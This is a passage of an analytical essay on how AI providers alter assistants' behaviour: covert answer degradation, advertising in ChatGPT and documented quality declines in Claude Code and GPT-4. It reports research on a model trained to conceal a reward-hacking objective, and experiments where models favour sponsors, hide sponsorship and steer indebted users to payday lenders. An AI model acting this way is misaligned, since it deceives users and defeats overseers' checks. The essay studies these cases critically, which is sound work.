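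Zvi Mowshowitz's *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* quotes Anthropic's list of three ways to weaken the model's answers: altering the prompt, adjusting the model's internal activity while it writes (steering vectors), or applying a small amount of extra training (parameter-efficient fine-tuning). Anthropic expected to affect about 0.03% of traffic, concentrated in fewer than 0.1% of organisations. The share of weakened answers within those organisations could be much higher. It would be roughly 30% if they sent an average amount of traffic, or about 3% if they sent ten times the average.

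Anthropic gave two reasons. First, its terms already forbade customers to use Claude to build competing models, but it expected the worst offenders to ignore them. Second, it worried about speeding up other developers whose safeguards might be weaker than its own. *Thoughts on Claude Fable's silent safeguards* (2026), a LessWrong essay, suggests a third reason for the secrecy. People trying to get around a filter learn much less from a quietly worse answer than from a visible refusal.

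The same secrecy would have hidden Anthropic's mistakes. Users complain when a filter wrongly blocks them, and according to the essay, these complaints made earlier filters more precise. Users can't report a false alarm they don't know about, so the filter could have grown broader without anyone outside Anthropic noticing. The essay's author and many colleagues in AI safety research couldn't tell whether their work would trigger the filter, and they became very reluctant to use the model.

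Researchers and developers objected within hours of the release. On 10 June, Anthropic told Fortune that it would make the restriction visible and apologised for "the wrong tradeoff". Flagged requests would now go openly to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, as requests about cybersecurity and biology already did. The company warned that the change might lead the filter to flag a larger number of harmless requests. A changelog in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) records that an earlier version described the original safeguards.

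One reader of the LessWrong essay was later switched to Opus 4.8 while checking the mathematics in a machine-learning paper. The reader was notified, but the work was good enough that they would not have known otherwise. This is a single anecdote, and the switch was visible, but it suggests that even an expert may not notice when an answer comes from a weaker model.

### Objectives that a model conceals

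A provider could also train an objective into the model itself, where no prompt would reveal it. In *Auditing language models for hidden objectives*, Marks, Treutlein and colleagues (2025), mostly at Anthropic, tested whether investigators could find such an objective. They trained a model on invented documents about flaws in the reward models that companies use to score answers. One supposed flaw was that recipes containing chocolate scored higher. They then trained the model to exploit some of these flaws and to avoid admitting it. The model also exploited flaws it had only read about, which suggests it had learned to pursue high scores in general.

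Four teams investigated the model without knowing what the researchers had trained it to do. Three teams had the model's weights and training data, and all three found the hidden objective. Their methods included searching the data and examining the model's internal activity. The fourth team could only exchange messages with the model, and it did not find the objective.

One team's failure is weak evidence of what outsiders can do, since a different team might have succeeded. But ordinary users are in a weaker position than that team was. They can't inspect the model, they usually talk to it through a system prompt they can't see, and they have no particular reason to be suspicious when, for example, a recipe includes an extra ingredient that could be a matter of taste.

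Millions of users see an assistant's answers and can detect a shift by comparing odd ones, as they did with Grok. This works best when an answer looks strange on its own. If each answer looks reasonable and the bias appears only across thousands of them, someone has to collect and count the answers to detect it.

The exercise shows that a company can train a concealed objective into a model, but it is not evidence that any company has done so with a commercial assistant.

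### Accidents, choices and intent

A company can change an assistant deliberately without intending the harm that results. The table distinguishes intended changes from intended harm, and most of its entries are based on the companies' own statements.

| Case | Did someone choose the change? | Did they intend the effect that people objected to? |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, April 2025 | Yes, OpenAI | No, according to OpenAI |
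| Grok and misinformation, February 2025 | Yes, one employee, according to xAI | Yes, the line openly shielded Musk and Trump |
| Grok and South Africa, May 2025 | Yes, someone who bypassed review | Unclear; the off-topic replies were probably a mistake |
| Grok's antisemitic posts, July 2025 | No, a code update revived old instructions, according to xAI | No, according to xAI |
| Grok and the media, July 2025 | Yes, xAI | Yes, though people dispute whether it was harmful |
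| Claude Fable 5, June 2026 | Yes, Anthropic | Yes, for the requests it targeted |

Proving that a provider knowingly exploited trust would require evidence that it expected a change to harm users and went ahead because it thought they would stay. None of these cases meets that standard.

OpenAI's release of a sycophantic GPT-4o update in April 2025 looks like carelessness. The company withdrew the update within days and admitted that it had overruled its testers, which it would be unlikely to do if it were trying to hide a profitable change. It had also discussed the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for some time without building a release test for it. Cheng and colleagues argue that developers have little incentive to curb sycophancy because it keeps people coming back. A company in that position can benefit from a harmful objective that nobody chose if it doesn't look hard for one.

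The Grok edits are harder to judge, because outsiders have only xAI's word for who ordered them. Two unapproved political edits in three months show at least that xAI's controls were weak. The Decoder saw a pattern of steering toward Musk's views, and the direction of the changes fits that reading, but it would also fit employees guessing what he wanted. Either explanation could be true without anyone having counted on users' trust.

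Anthropic's restriction comes closest. The company knew the affected users would get worse answers, and it chose a method that depended on their not noticing. They would have kept assuming that Fable 5's answers were the best it could produce, partly because earlier Claude models had given them good reason to. Anthropic also stood to gain, since the restriction would have slowed its competitors.

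But Anthropic published the policy on the day of the release, so it probably wasn't relying on users never finding out. Its stated aim was to stop work that its terms prohibited, and the restriction came with a new model rather than changing one that people already used. The disclosure was still poor. The LessWrong essay points out that the launch announcement omitted this restriction, although it listed the other restricted areas and promised to tell users whenever those filters acted.

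Two readers of the essay noted that Anthropic could have imposed the restriction without mentioning it. One thought Anthropic disclosed the policy because some of its own researchers would have objected to secrecy, and because a leak would have damaged its reputation far more.

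## Advertising and sponsored recommendations

Companies will pay to have an assistant recommend their products, so advertising is the clearest commercial test of whether the assistant keeps serving its users. The assistant's objective changes when payment affects the answer itself, such as which hotel the assistant names first or which drawback it leaves out, but not when an ad is only displayed beside the answer.

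### ChatGPT's ads since January 2026

OpenAI published its advertising rules before it showed any ads. In *Our approach to advertising and expanding access to ChatGPT*, dated 16 January 2026, it promised "answer independence". Ads would not influence ChatGPT's answers, which OpenAI would optimise for what was most helpful to the user, and ads would always be separate and labelled. It also promised to keep conversations private from advertisers, not to optimise for time spent in ChatGPT, and always to offer a way to avoid ads, including an ad-free paid plan. The last promise left room for ads on other paid plans, as *ChatGPT Shows Ads* points out.

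OpenAI began testing ads in ChatGPT in the US on 9 February, for adults on the Free plan and the $8-a-month Go plan. According to OpenAI's *Testing ads in ChatGPT* (2026), the company matched ads to the topic of the conversation, the user's past chats and their responses to earlier ads. People on the Free plan could turn ads off in exchange for fewer daily messages.

OpenAI announced ad pilots in Canada, Australia and New Zealand on 26 March, and by 11 August it had launched ads in the United Kingdom, Mexico, Brazil, Japan and South Korea. By the end of August, according to OpenAI's *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026), ads were available in more than 40 countries and ad revenue was running at $1 billion a year.

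ChatGPT had more than a billion weekly users by then, so ads brought in about $1 per user per year. Axios' *OpenAI launches self-serve ad platform* (2026) reported that OpenAI's goal was $100 billion a year in ad revenue by 2030, which would be about $100 per user with the same number of users. In Sobel's model of credibility, even a hostile adviser tells the truth while the stakes are low, so OpenAI's conduct at $1 per user is weak evidence of how it would behave at $100.

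OpenAI cited users' trust as a reason to expand advertising. In March it reported "no impact on consumer trust metrics", and in August it called its trust measures strong. These results suggest that people tolerate the ads, but they don't show that the answers are independent, because trust would also stay high if payment shaped the answers and nobody noticed.

During the test, OpenAI kept ads away from health, mental health and politics. By August it allowed some health and finance ads and had changed its rules four times since March, according to *OpenAI Allows Some Health & Finance Ads In ChatGPT* (Southern, 2026). OpenAI had described the exclusion as a condition of the test, so the change didn't break a promise. But a user who remembered the January announcement and missed the later changes would have been wrong about the rules.

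Ads are also becoming more like conversations. In August, MarTech's *OpenAI ad experiment could change what happens after the click* (2026) described ads that appeared to open a business's own AI agent, which answered questions, recommended products and collected potential customers' details. In September, OpenAI introduced a format called Sponsored Agents. A seller's agent has a different objective from ChatGPT's. A label can make that clear, but people may still extend their trust in ChatGPT to a seller's agent they reach through it.

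In October, OpenAI described how it chooses ads. *OpenAI Details How ChatGPT's LLM Ad Stack Selects And Serves Ads* (Osmundson, 2026) reports that a custom language model works out what the user wants over several messages, runs an auction and places the sponsored material. This system can use information from the conversation, but for answers to stay independent, the model writing them must receive no information about the advertisers. Users see only the finished page, so they can't confirm that this condition is met.

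### Who sees ads, and where they appear

In *Understanding the beginning of advertising on ChatGPT*, published by the Brookings Institution in October, Friedler, Lurie and Metaxa (2026) analyze who sees ads on ChatGPT's free and low-cost plans. They had worked with Ro Encarnación on an audit that used 91 simulated accounts to represent people of different incomes and ethnic groups. They collected 3,602 ads from 191 advertisers over more than 127,000 conversations, according to Communicate Online's *ChatGPT's first Ads reveal who is seeing them*.

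Accounts representing people with lower incomes were more likely to get ads. Each additional $1,000 of median household income lowered the odds of an ad by about 2%, and an extra $10,000 lowered them by about 18%. The researchers found no significant relationship with race, but their sample was too small to rule one out.

The audit doesn't show that OpenAI aims ads at poorer people, because advertisers may have chosen those audiences or the simulated accounts may have had different kinds of conversation. But people who can afford the Plus plan see no ads, so if advertising began to affect answers on the cheaper plans, people with less money would probably bear most of the harm.

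The researchers also found that ads were clearly separate from ChatGPT's answers. SE Ranking's *ChatGPT shows ads on 1 in 4 commercial queries*, a study by a company that sells search-marketing tools, found that in 96% of placements the advertiser was not among the sources the answer cited. This is mildly reassuring, because a company that had paid to influence the answer would probably be cited more often. But an answer could help an advertiser without citing it, by omitting a cheaper rival or emphasizing the features the advertiser does well. Detecting this would require comparing answers to the same question with and without a sponsor.

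### What other providers do

AINews reports that Anthropic keeps Claude free of ads and describes it as a "space to think". The company has made this a selling point against OpenAI. Users would easily notice an ad in Claude, but a hidden payment for a recommendation would be as hard to detect there as in ChatGPT, though a company with no advertising business has less reason to arrange one.

Google's position has been less settled. In January it said it had no current plans for ads in its Gemini app, according to Fortune (2026). By spring, Search Engine Land reported that Gemini still had no sponsored placements but that Google had not ruled them out. In September, The Media Online's *Advertising is coming to AI chatbots* (2026) described advertising as moving into Gemini as well as ChatGPT. Google already sells ads in its AI search products. It added them to AI Overviews, the summaries above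 its search results, on desktop in May 2025 and extended them to 11 more countries by December.

Companies can also pay to influence an assistant's answers without dealing with its provider. IPA's *The AI platform updates agencies need on their radar* describes how TIME, the magazine publisher, produces articles for AI systems to read, including information sponsored by brands. An assistant that draws on such an article may repeat the sponsored claims without the "sponsored" label. The user then gets an answer that a brand paid to influence, which can happen without any change to the assistant's objective. The search company Perplexity has reportedly blocked this material.

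### What models do when told to favour a sponsor

*Ads in AI Chatbots?* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) is the most detailed test of how models handle these conflicts. It was released in April and revised in August, and the figures here are from the April version. The researchers wrote system prompts that gently encouraged models to favour sponsors, then gave them requests in which doing so would leave the user worse off. They judged the replies by the norms of cooperative conversation, which require a speaker to be truthful, relevant, clear and as informative as the listener needs.

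The experiment shows what models do when someone tells them to favour a sponsor. It is not evidence that OpenAI, xAI or any other provider gives its own assistant such an instruction.

In the first experiment, a user wanted a flight, and the sponsored one cost almost twice as much as an otherwise similar alternative. Most of the 23 models recommended the sponsored flight more than half the time. Later experiments tested fewer models for subtler ways of serving the sponsor.

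| What the user wanted | What the model might do for the sponsor | How often it did |
|---|---|---|
| A flight | Recommend one costing almost twice as much | Grok 4.1 Fast: 83% |
| To book with a particular airline that wasn't a sponsor | Bring up the sponsored flight anyway | GPT-5.1: up to 94%; Grok 4.1 Fast: 100% |
| The same | Describe the sponsored flight more favourably, once it had come up | Grok 4.1 Fast: 93–97%; Claude 4.5 Opus: 0–4% |
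| The same | Leave out the price | 21% on average |
| The same | Hide the fact that the flight was sponsored | 65% on average |
| Help with a maths problem | Solve it but also promote a paid study service | Grok 4.1 Fast: 47%; Gemini 3 Pro: 39%; Claude 4.5 Opus: 25%; GPT-5.1: 0% |
| Advice on serious money troubles | Suggest a payday lender, which offers short loans at very high cost | Claude 4.5 Opus: 0–1%; every other model: at least 60% |

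Wu and colleagues found no false statements by the models about the flights' cost, duration or stopovers. But the models usually left out the sponsorship, which a user can't look up on an airline's website. Even Claude 4.5 Opus, which refused to promote payday loans and rarely praised the sponsored flight, hid the sponsorship at least 95% of the time when it mentioned that flight.

The payday-loan result is particularly worrying because the models had instructions to promote the lenders only when necessary for the user's benefit. A provider could write such an instruction in good faith and still have an assistant that steers indebted users to predatory lenders. The maths result is more encouraging because all the models tried to solve the problem every time, rather than withholding help to push the user toward the paid service.

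Wu and colleagues also varied the sponsor's commission and the user's wealth to find out what the models were responding to. They fitted this formula to each model's choices:

**log-odds of recommending the sponsor = α + β × (cheaper fare − sponsored fare) / wealth + γ × commission rate × sponsored fare**

α is the model's general leaning toward the sponsor. The second term is negative because the sponsored flight costs more, and its effect is largest when the user is poor. A model with a high β gives more weight to that loss, and one with a high γ gives more weight to the company's commission.

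Almost all the models favored the sponsor moderately or strongly. Most also took the user's wealth into account, but they responded less consistently to the size of the commission. This looks more like loosely following an instruction than trying to earn the company as much as possible. However, some of the commission's effect may have been hidden, because a model that already recommends the sponsor nearly every time can't do so much more often.

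On average, models recommended the expensive ticket 21% of the time when users could afford only the cheaper one, and 31% of the time when users could afford neither. Grok 4.1 Fast with reasoning recommended the expensive ticket to poorer users 93% of the time.

Greater reasoning effort didn't reliably protect users. It lowered the rate of sponsored recommendations by about 9 percentage points for users who seemed poor and raised it by about 17 points for those who seemed well off. The models inferred users' wealth from details such as occupation. An assistant could treat rich and poor users differently without the provider instructing it to.

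The researchers then told models to serve only the user, only the company, or both equally. Most models moved in the intended direction but often stopped well short of putting the user first. GPT-5.1 and GPT-5 Mini instead recommended the sponsor more often under almost every version of the instruction, often more than 90% of the time even when told to consider only the user. A published system prompt that tells an assistant to put users first would therefore be poor evidence that the assistant does so.

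Wu and colleagues reworded their original prompt twice and got similar results, so the findings don't depend on one wording. But they tested models through prompts alone, mostly on flights, with price as the main stake. The OpenAI models they used are also older than the ones ChatGPT now runs, and newer models may behave differently.

Users can defend themselves against some of this steering. *Just Ask for a Table* (2026) repeated the flight test on ten open-source models and two from OpenAI, adding a short user request for a table. The most effective request cut sponsored recommendations by a factor of 47 on average in the open-source models and to zero in OpenAI's. A table probably helps because it puts the prices side by side. It would help much less with choosing between pension funds, where the important differences may not fit in a column. Users also have to suspect a problem before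 they think to ask for a table.

### Do people notice hidden ads?

In *GenAI Advertising*, Tang, Sun and colleagues (2024) at the University of Michigan tested whether people notice ads inside a chatbot's answers. They built a chatbot that guessed users' interests from what they typed and worked suitable products into its replies. They recruited 179 people in the United States and told them the study was about the chatbot's personality. One group got no ads, one got unlabelled ads, and one got the same kind of ads with a "Sponsored" link at the bottom right of each reply with an ad. Half of each group used GPT-4o and half used the older GPT-3.5.

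Participants spent about half an hour on tasks such as planning meals or drafting a cover letter. Depending on the version, between 67% and 88% of those shown ads noticed products or brands, but fewer recognised them as advertising. Some assumed the chatbot had named LinkedIn or Coursera because they were popular. About half of those shown labelled ads didn't notice the label, and only three or four people clicked on it.

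In one experiment, participants using GPT-4o rated the chatbot as more credible and helpful when its responses included unlabelled ads than when they had no ads, partly because some participants mistook the product links for references. Each version had only about 30 participants, so the difference may be due to chance. Ratings were lower when the ads were labelled, and many participants called the practice manipulative once the researchers asked about it.

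Users who suspect that an assistant is steering them can't rely on its answer when they ask. One participant asked the chatbot whether it was being paid to advertise, and it said no. That may have been technically true, since no advertiser was paying for the experiment, but the participant felt lied to.

The ads barely affected the chatbot's scores on standard tests. A smaller GPT-4o model with ads scored within one percentage point of the same model without them on four of six tests, which covered reading, maths and science. It scored two to three points lower on the other two, which covered general knowledge and programming. An AI judge rated the quality of its conversations lower in every category, but a company or outside tester who checked only whether answers were correct could easily miss that the assistant had begun to serve advertisers.

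Evidence that the ads changed people's choices is much weaker. Tang and Shin (2026), in *You probably wouldn't notice if an AI chatbot slipped ads*, write that many participants said the AI had influenced their decisions. But the 21 people who planned to follow its suggestions mostly talked about diet, exercise and health, and some of them had seen no ads. Their comments show that people take advice from chatbots, but not that they buy what an advertiser paid to promote.

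The chatbot also advertised far more heavily than a careful provider would. It promoted a product in every reply where one was even slightly relevant, which came to about eight times per conversation. Rarer ads would be harder to spot. However, few participants had reason to expect ads in 2024, and people who now see them in ChatGPT may be more suspicious.

An experiment can measure influence better by giving people a real choice. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (2026), participants picked an e-book to receive from a real catalogue and could later give it up for $1 in cash. Some used a search page that ranked sponsored books near the top. Others used a chatbot that either listed those books first with neutral descriptions or argued for them. The researchers recorded whether people chose a sponsored book, whether they kept it, and whether they detected any bias. This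 design separates the effect of a book's position from the effect of the chatbot's arguments, which Tang and colleagues could not do.

### Do labels protect people?

Labelling a chatbot as AI can fail to make it less persuasive, even when people notice the label. In *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026), people talked to a chatbot that argued for a policy. Their support rose by 12.6 points out of 100 without a label and by 13.1 points with one, even though almost 98% of the labelled group remembered the label. Disclosing the chatbot's intent to persuade did reduce persuasion. For advertising, this suggests that "this reply is trying to sell you something" would protect people better than a small notice that AI wrote the reply, although people may respond differently when buying something than when judging a policy.

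Lower trust doesn't necessarily mean less influence. *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026) tested labels on a flattering chatbot. Labels that warned about the flattery slightly lowered people's trust in the chatbot and their wish to use it again, by 0.1 to 0.2 standard deviations, but had little effect on how far people followed its advice. If "Sponsored" labels work the same way, they could reduce users' goodwill toward a provider without protecting them much, giving the provider a reason to make the labels as inconspicuous as the rules allow.

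Ad labels work best on content that is clearly separate from the answer, such as a box below it. If a hotel's payment moved it from third to first in an assistant's recommendations and shortened the paragraph about its noisy street, there would be no single sentence to label as an ad.

### Whether to believe "answer independence"

OpenAI's critics doubt that anyone outside the company can check its promise. The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *OpenAI's New Business Model* argues that users can't tell whether an answer has been subtly altered to favour a product, because they have no access to the model's training. OpenAI can also revise its principles, as it revised its limits on health ads. Critics also worry that a company will come to depend on advertising revenue. Schneier on Security's *Could ChatGPT Convince You to Buy Something?* points to Google, which typically gets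 80% to 90% of its revenue from advertising.

OpenAI replies that it chooses ads separately from answers, labels them, and offers plans without them. It also has a lot to lose if users stop trusting ChatGPT, since that trust is why they use it for personal matters. The record so far supports the company. In August it repeated its January promise of independent answers in much the same terms, ads in the Brookings audit appeared where OpenAI said they would, and none of the evidence above shows that an advertiser has bought a change in an answer.

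A separate ad system would stop advertisers' names from reaching the model that writes the answers, but payment could still affect those answers through training. Most ChatGPT campaigns now use bids based on clicks or on results such as purchases, so OpenAI tends to earn more when users act on an ad. If it compared two versions of a model partly on ad revenue, the version whose answers left people more willing to buy would do better, even if nobody had told it to sell anything. OpenAI's sycophantic GPT-4o update arose similarly, from a reward that seemed harmless. There is no evidence that OpenAI counts ad revenue when it chooses models, and doing so would be hard to reconcile with its principles, but separating the ad system from the model wouldn't prevent it.

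Ad-free plans keep subscribers from seeing ads, but they protect subscribers from biased answers only if the plans use a model that advertising hasn't shaped. They also let outsiders check for bias by asking the same question on a free and a paid account and comparing the replies, though the two plans may run different models for reasons unrelated to advertising.

The strength of the reputational deterrent depends on how much of OpenAI's income comes from ads. Suppose biased answers would raise ad revenue by half, and exposure would cost the company a tenth of its total income over the same period. Both figures are invented. If *s* is the share of income that comes from ads, biasing the answers pays when

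**chance of exposure < 0.5 × s / 0.1 = 5s**

Ad revenue of $1 billion a year is 5% of the $20 billion that OpenAI took in during 2025. At that share, biased answers would be profitable only if the chance of exposure were below 25%. If ads made up 10% of revenue, the threshold would be 50%, and above 20%, biased answers would be profitable even if exposure were certain. The real thresholds could be very different, and a scandal might cost far more than a tenth of income. But as long as most of OpenAI's money comes from elsewhere, biasing answers would risk a large business to improve a small one. That deterrent will weaken if advertising grows as the company hopes.

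## Documented declines in quality and how they were found

Each of these calculations used an invented number for the chance of exposure. Past declines in quality give some evidence about the real chance, because companies have published when a fault began, when users started complaining and when engineers found the cause. These declines were accidents or choices about speed and cost, so they show whether people notice worse work, but not whether they would notice advice that serves someone else.

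### Claude Code in March and April 2026

Three changes made Anthropic's programming assistant worse that spring. On 4 March, the company lowered the default reasoning effort. On 26 March, it introduced a bug that kept discarding Claude's earlier reasoning, and on 16 April it added an instruction to keep replies short. Anthropic had undone all three changes by 20 April and explained them in a postmortem on 23 April.

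Soon after the first change, users began reporting that Claude Code felt less intelligent. Anthropic had expected some loss, because its tests had found medium effort slightly worse and much faster on most tasks, but it misjudged how much users would mind. Some users missed the message announcing the new default. One developer, replying to Boris Cherny of the Claude Code team on the forum Hacker News, had learned of the change only after the quality of the output "nosedived", and spent about a day repairing the damage.

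The bug was harder to find. The faulty code passed human and automated review, several kinds of automated test, and everyday use by Anthropic's staff. It caused trouble only in sessions left idle for more than an hour, which Anthropic considered a corner case, but some customers normally worked that way. Willison (2026) counted 11 such sessions on his own computer and estimated that he spent more time prompting in old sessions than in new ones.

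Two unrelated experiments then hid the bug from employees looking for it. One ran only on Anthropic's internal servers. The other changed how the program displayed Claude's reasoning and happened to suppress the bug in most command-line sessions, so employees missed it even when they tested the public version. They needed more than a week to confirm the cause. The bug was almost certainly an accident, since it also stopped Anthropic's servers from reusing stored work, which made each request cost more to process.

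The third change limited Claude to 25 words between actions and 100 words in a final reply, unless the task needed more detail. Anthropic had tested it for several weeks without seeing a decline. After users' complaints about the earlier changes led to an investigation, engineers removed lines from the system prompt one at a time and ran a broader set of tests. One test showed a 3% drop for both of the models they tried, which is too small for one person to notice in a few days' work.

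Anthropic said that people who sent feedback or posted reproducible examples made the fixes possible. The dates support this, because users were reporting a decline while the company's own tests still showed nothing. Users had to persist, since Anthropic at first implied that nothing was wrong and that they were largely to blame, according to Nolan (2026) in *Anthropic says engineering missteps were behind Claude Code's monthlong decline*.

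Many users suspected that Anthropic was quietly saving computing power, and the company had a motive to do so. It told Nolan that demand had stretched its infrastructure. It had also capped usage at peak hours and tested a pricing page, shown to about 2% of new subscribers, on which the $20 plan no longer included Claude Code. Cherny described medium effort as a sweet spot on the "intelligence-latency/cost curve", so cost was a factor in the decision, though that could mean customers' costs as well as Anthropic's. The company denies ever degrading its models on purpose.

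### One team's logs

Some users measured the decline themselves. Ben Vanik (2026), in *Extended Thinking Is Load-Bearing for Senior Engineering Workflows*, analysed 6,852 Claude Code session files from four programming projects, covering 30 January to 1 April. The files contain 234,760 tool calls (single actions such as reading a file or running a command). Stella Laurenzo, an AI director at the chipmaker AMD, published the findings on GitHub.

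| Measure | 30 Jan–12 Feb | 13 Feb–7 Mar | 8–23 Mar | 24 Mar–1 Apr |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Files read per edit | 6.6 | 2.8 | 2.0 | Not given |
| Edits to a file Claude had not recently read | 6.2% | 24.2% | 33.7% | Not given |
| Visible self-corrections ("oh wait") per 1,000 tool calls | 8.2 | 15.9 | 21.0 | 26.6 |
| Interruptions by the user per 1,000 tool calls | 0.9 | 1.9 | 5.9 | 11.4 |

A programmer who changes a file without reading it is likely to break something nearby. Vanik, for example, describes Claude inserting new code between a function and the comment that explained it. The measures also track different behaviour by both Claude and the user, and all of them got worse, so it is hard to dismiss the decline as the result of someone's bad mood.

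The size of the decline is much less certain. Claude had deleted most of Vanik's January logs, so the good period in the data is short. The 72 edits to unread files in that period were 6.2% of its total, so it contained only about 1,160 edits, compared with about 14,900 between 8 and 23 March. By the same arithmetic, the rate of 0.9 interruptions per thousand calls is based on about 15 interruptions.

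Vanik also changed how he worked, going from one to three sessions at a time in February to between five and ten or more, across ten projects, in early March. Different work needs different amounts of reading. In the weekly figures, reads per edit had already fallen about 70% during the period he considered good, from 21.8 in the last days of January to 6.3 the following week. The later fall, from 6.6 to 2.0, was also about 70%.

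One of the more striking figures is partly an artefact of how Vanik collected it. His script to catch Claude trying to stop early or disown a failure fired 173 times in 17 days, after never having fired before 8 March. He wrote the script in response to the problem and added each phrase it looked for after an incident, so the earlier zero is weak evidence that the behaviour was absent before then.

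Claude Opus 4.6 also wrote the analysis, and ended it with a plea to "give me back my ability to think". Anyone with the logs could recount the file reads, but the interpretation is one-sided. For example, Claude inferred that Anthropic was rationing reasoning according to load, because the typical length of reasoning varied 8.8-fold between hours of the day in March, up from 2.6-fold before. The highest hour had only 13 records, and another high one had 50. Without those two hours, the March figure is also about 2.6. Reasoning was shorter outside working hours than during them, the opposite of what users had suspected.

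### What Anthropic's explanation leaves open

Vanik attributed the decline to a change Anthropic rolled out in early March that hid Claude's reasoning from users. Cherny replied that the change affected only the display and that Claude reasoned as much as before. Cherny added that the stored logs no longer contained the reasoning, which could mislead a model reading them.

Vanik's own estimates support Cherny on this point. Each block of reasoning carries a signature, and where both were visible, their lengths were closely correlated (0.971). From the signatures, Vanik estimated a median of about 2,200 characters of reasoning up to 8 February, 720 in late February, 560 in the first days of March, and 600 once all of it was hidden. The estimated length therefore barely changed when the reasoning was hidden, though users could no longer see how short it had already become.

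The February decline is harder to explain, because reads per edit had fallen to 2.8 by the week of 16 February, more than two weeks before the first change in Anthropic's postmortem. Cherny suggested adaptive thinking, in which the model decides how long to reason, as a possible cause. Claude Code began using it on 9 February, with the release of Opus 4.6.

Cherny later read five conversations from a user who had kept effort on high. Claude had done no reasoning in the turns where it invented details, such as a version number, while the turns with deep reasoning were correct. He concluded that adaptive thinking was giving some turns too little reasoning. The user then turned adaptive thinking off and still got poor results, so it can't be the whole explanation. A new model may work differently, and Vanik's tasks may have changed.

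InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* concluded that the symptoms in the logs closely matched the three causes Anthropic identified. That seems right for March and April but not for February. Anthropic's postmortem doesn't mention adaptive thinking, so either Anthropic ruled it out without saying so or the postmortem is incomplete.

Other figures that circulated at the time deserve less weight. Nolan cites tests by the security company Veracode, in which Opus 4.7 introduced a vulnerability in 52% of coding tasks. That is hardly a decline from the older Opus 4.1, which did so in 51%, though OpenAI's models did better, at around 30%. Dave Kennedy, who runs the security firm TrustedSec, said his team had measured a 47% drop in Claude's code quality. He also warned that novice developers wouldn't catch the flaws.

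### Server faults in August and September 2025

Anthropic had been through something similar seven months earlier. Its *A Postmortem of Three Recent Issues* (2025) describes three bugs in the systems that run Claude:

- From 5 August, some requests to the Sonnet 4 model went to servers set up for much longer conversations, and the answers were worse.
- From 25 August, a faulty setting occasionally put Thai or Chinese characters into English answers, or syntax errors into code.
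- Also from 25 August, a fault in a compiler (software that translates programs into machine instructions) sometimes made the system discard the most likely next word. The same prompt could work once and fail the next time.

The first bug gives a rough idea of how large a fault must be before people notice. It affected about 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests for more than three weeks. On 29 August, a routine change in how Anthropic spread traffic across its servers increased that share, which reached 16% in the worst hour on 31 August. Negative reports jumped on 29 August. Two other bugs had started just before, so the jump can't be attributed to this one alone, but the quiet weeks at 0.8% suggest that a rare fault can last a long time without an outcry.

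An average also doesn't show how unevenly a problem affects users. About 30% of Claude Code users had at least one message sent to the wrong server, and a user whose first message went there was likely to have later ones sent there too. Some people therefore had repeated problems while most noticed none, which made their reports seem contradictory.

Willison quotes Anthropic's explanation that its tests missed these problems partly because Claude "often recovers well from isolated mistakes". A test that checks only whether a task was completed misses errors that the model corrected along the way. Privacy rules also kept engineers from reading conversations that users had not reported. When complaints rose sharply, nobody at first connected them with a routine traffic change. InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025) quotes one engineer who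 found the apparent lack of unit tests, which check small pieces of code separately, most interesting.

In its incident report, *Model output quality* (2025), Anthropic thanked users for the detailed reports that had helped it isolate the bugs, and promised more sensitive tests and continuous testing of its live systems. Those measures didn't prevent the 2026 failures, which arose in Claude Code itself. The model and the developers' service were unaffected, so tests of either would have given normal results.

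In both years Anthropic denied lowering quality on purpose, and in 2025 it said, "We never reduce model quality due to demand, time of day, or server load." Nothing in the technical detail contradicts this. Outsiders can't confirm it, but such a definite statement would harm the company if a leak or a subpoena showed it to be false.

### The 2023 argument about GPT-4

In mid-2023, less than a year after ChatGPT's release, many users believed that GPT-4 had got worse, and a study seemed to prove them right. *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023) compared the March and June versions of two OpenAI models. In the paper's first release, GPT-4 was asked whether each of 500 numbers was prime, and its accuracy fell from 97.6% in the March version to 2.4% in the June version. Scientific American's *Yes, AI Models Can Get Worse over Time* led with this result.

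All 500 numbers in the test were prime. In *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?*, Narayanan and Kapoor repeated the test with 500 numbers that were not prime and found that neither version of GPT-4 was really checking, since the March version almost always guessed "prime" and the June version almost always guessed "not prime". They also objected to the programming test, which failed the June version for putting extra text around its code and did not check whether the code was correct.

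Chen and colleagues then revised the paper, using 500 primes and 500 non-primes. GPT-4's accuracy still fell, from 84.0% to 51.1%, which is about what guessing would achieve. The choice of numbers explains the difference between the two results. Narayanan and Kapoor had excluded any number with a factor below 30. Chen and colleagues drew their non-primes at random, and about four in five such numbers are divisible by 2, 3 or 5, which a model can easily detect. The March version detected these factors, but the June version answered without checking for them.

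Most of the drop in accuracy came from the June version skipping step-by-step reasoning. Chen and colleagues had told both versions to think step by step. The March version did, with answers averaging 638 characters, while the June version's answers averaged about four characters. Without that instruction, accuracy fell much less, from 59.6% to 51.0%. Claude Code's lower effort setting had a similar effect three years later. The model could still do the work but did less of it unless someone intervened.

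Narayanan and Kapoor distinguish between a model's capabilities and its behaviour. A model gets its capabilities from its first round of training, which is very expensive and which the company doesn't repeat. Later training is cheap and frequent, and can hide a capability or bring it out. They saw no evidence that GPT-4 had lost any capabilities, but accepted that users could suffer just as much as if it had, because prompts that had worked in March might fail in June.

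The study doesn't support a general claim of decline. The older GPT-3.5 improved from 49.6% to 76.2% on the prime number questions, and GPT-4 got better at questions that require combining several facts. Another project that tracked ChatGPT over time found mostly shifts of less than 5% on common tests. The study also didn't show that OpenAI was cutting costs, and Zaharia confirmed that he and his co-authors weren't suggesting that it was.

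### How often complaints are wrong

Sceptics in 2023 offered a simpler explanation for the complaints, which was that people notice more of a chatbot's faults as they use it more. Willison (2023) thought this more likely than a real decline, though he considered OpenAI's lack of release notes a serious problem in itself. In April 2026 he wrote that the complaints about Claude Code had been "grounded in real problems". Both judgements were reasonable given the evidence he had at the time.

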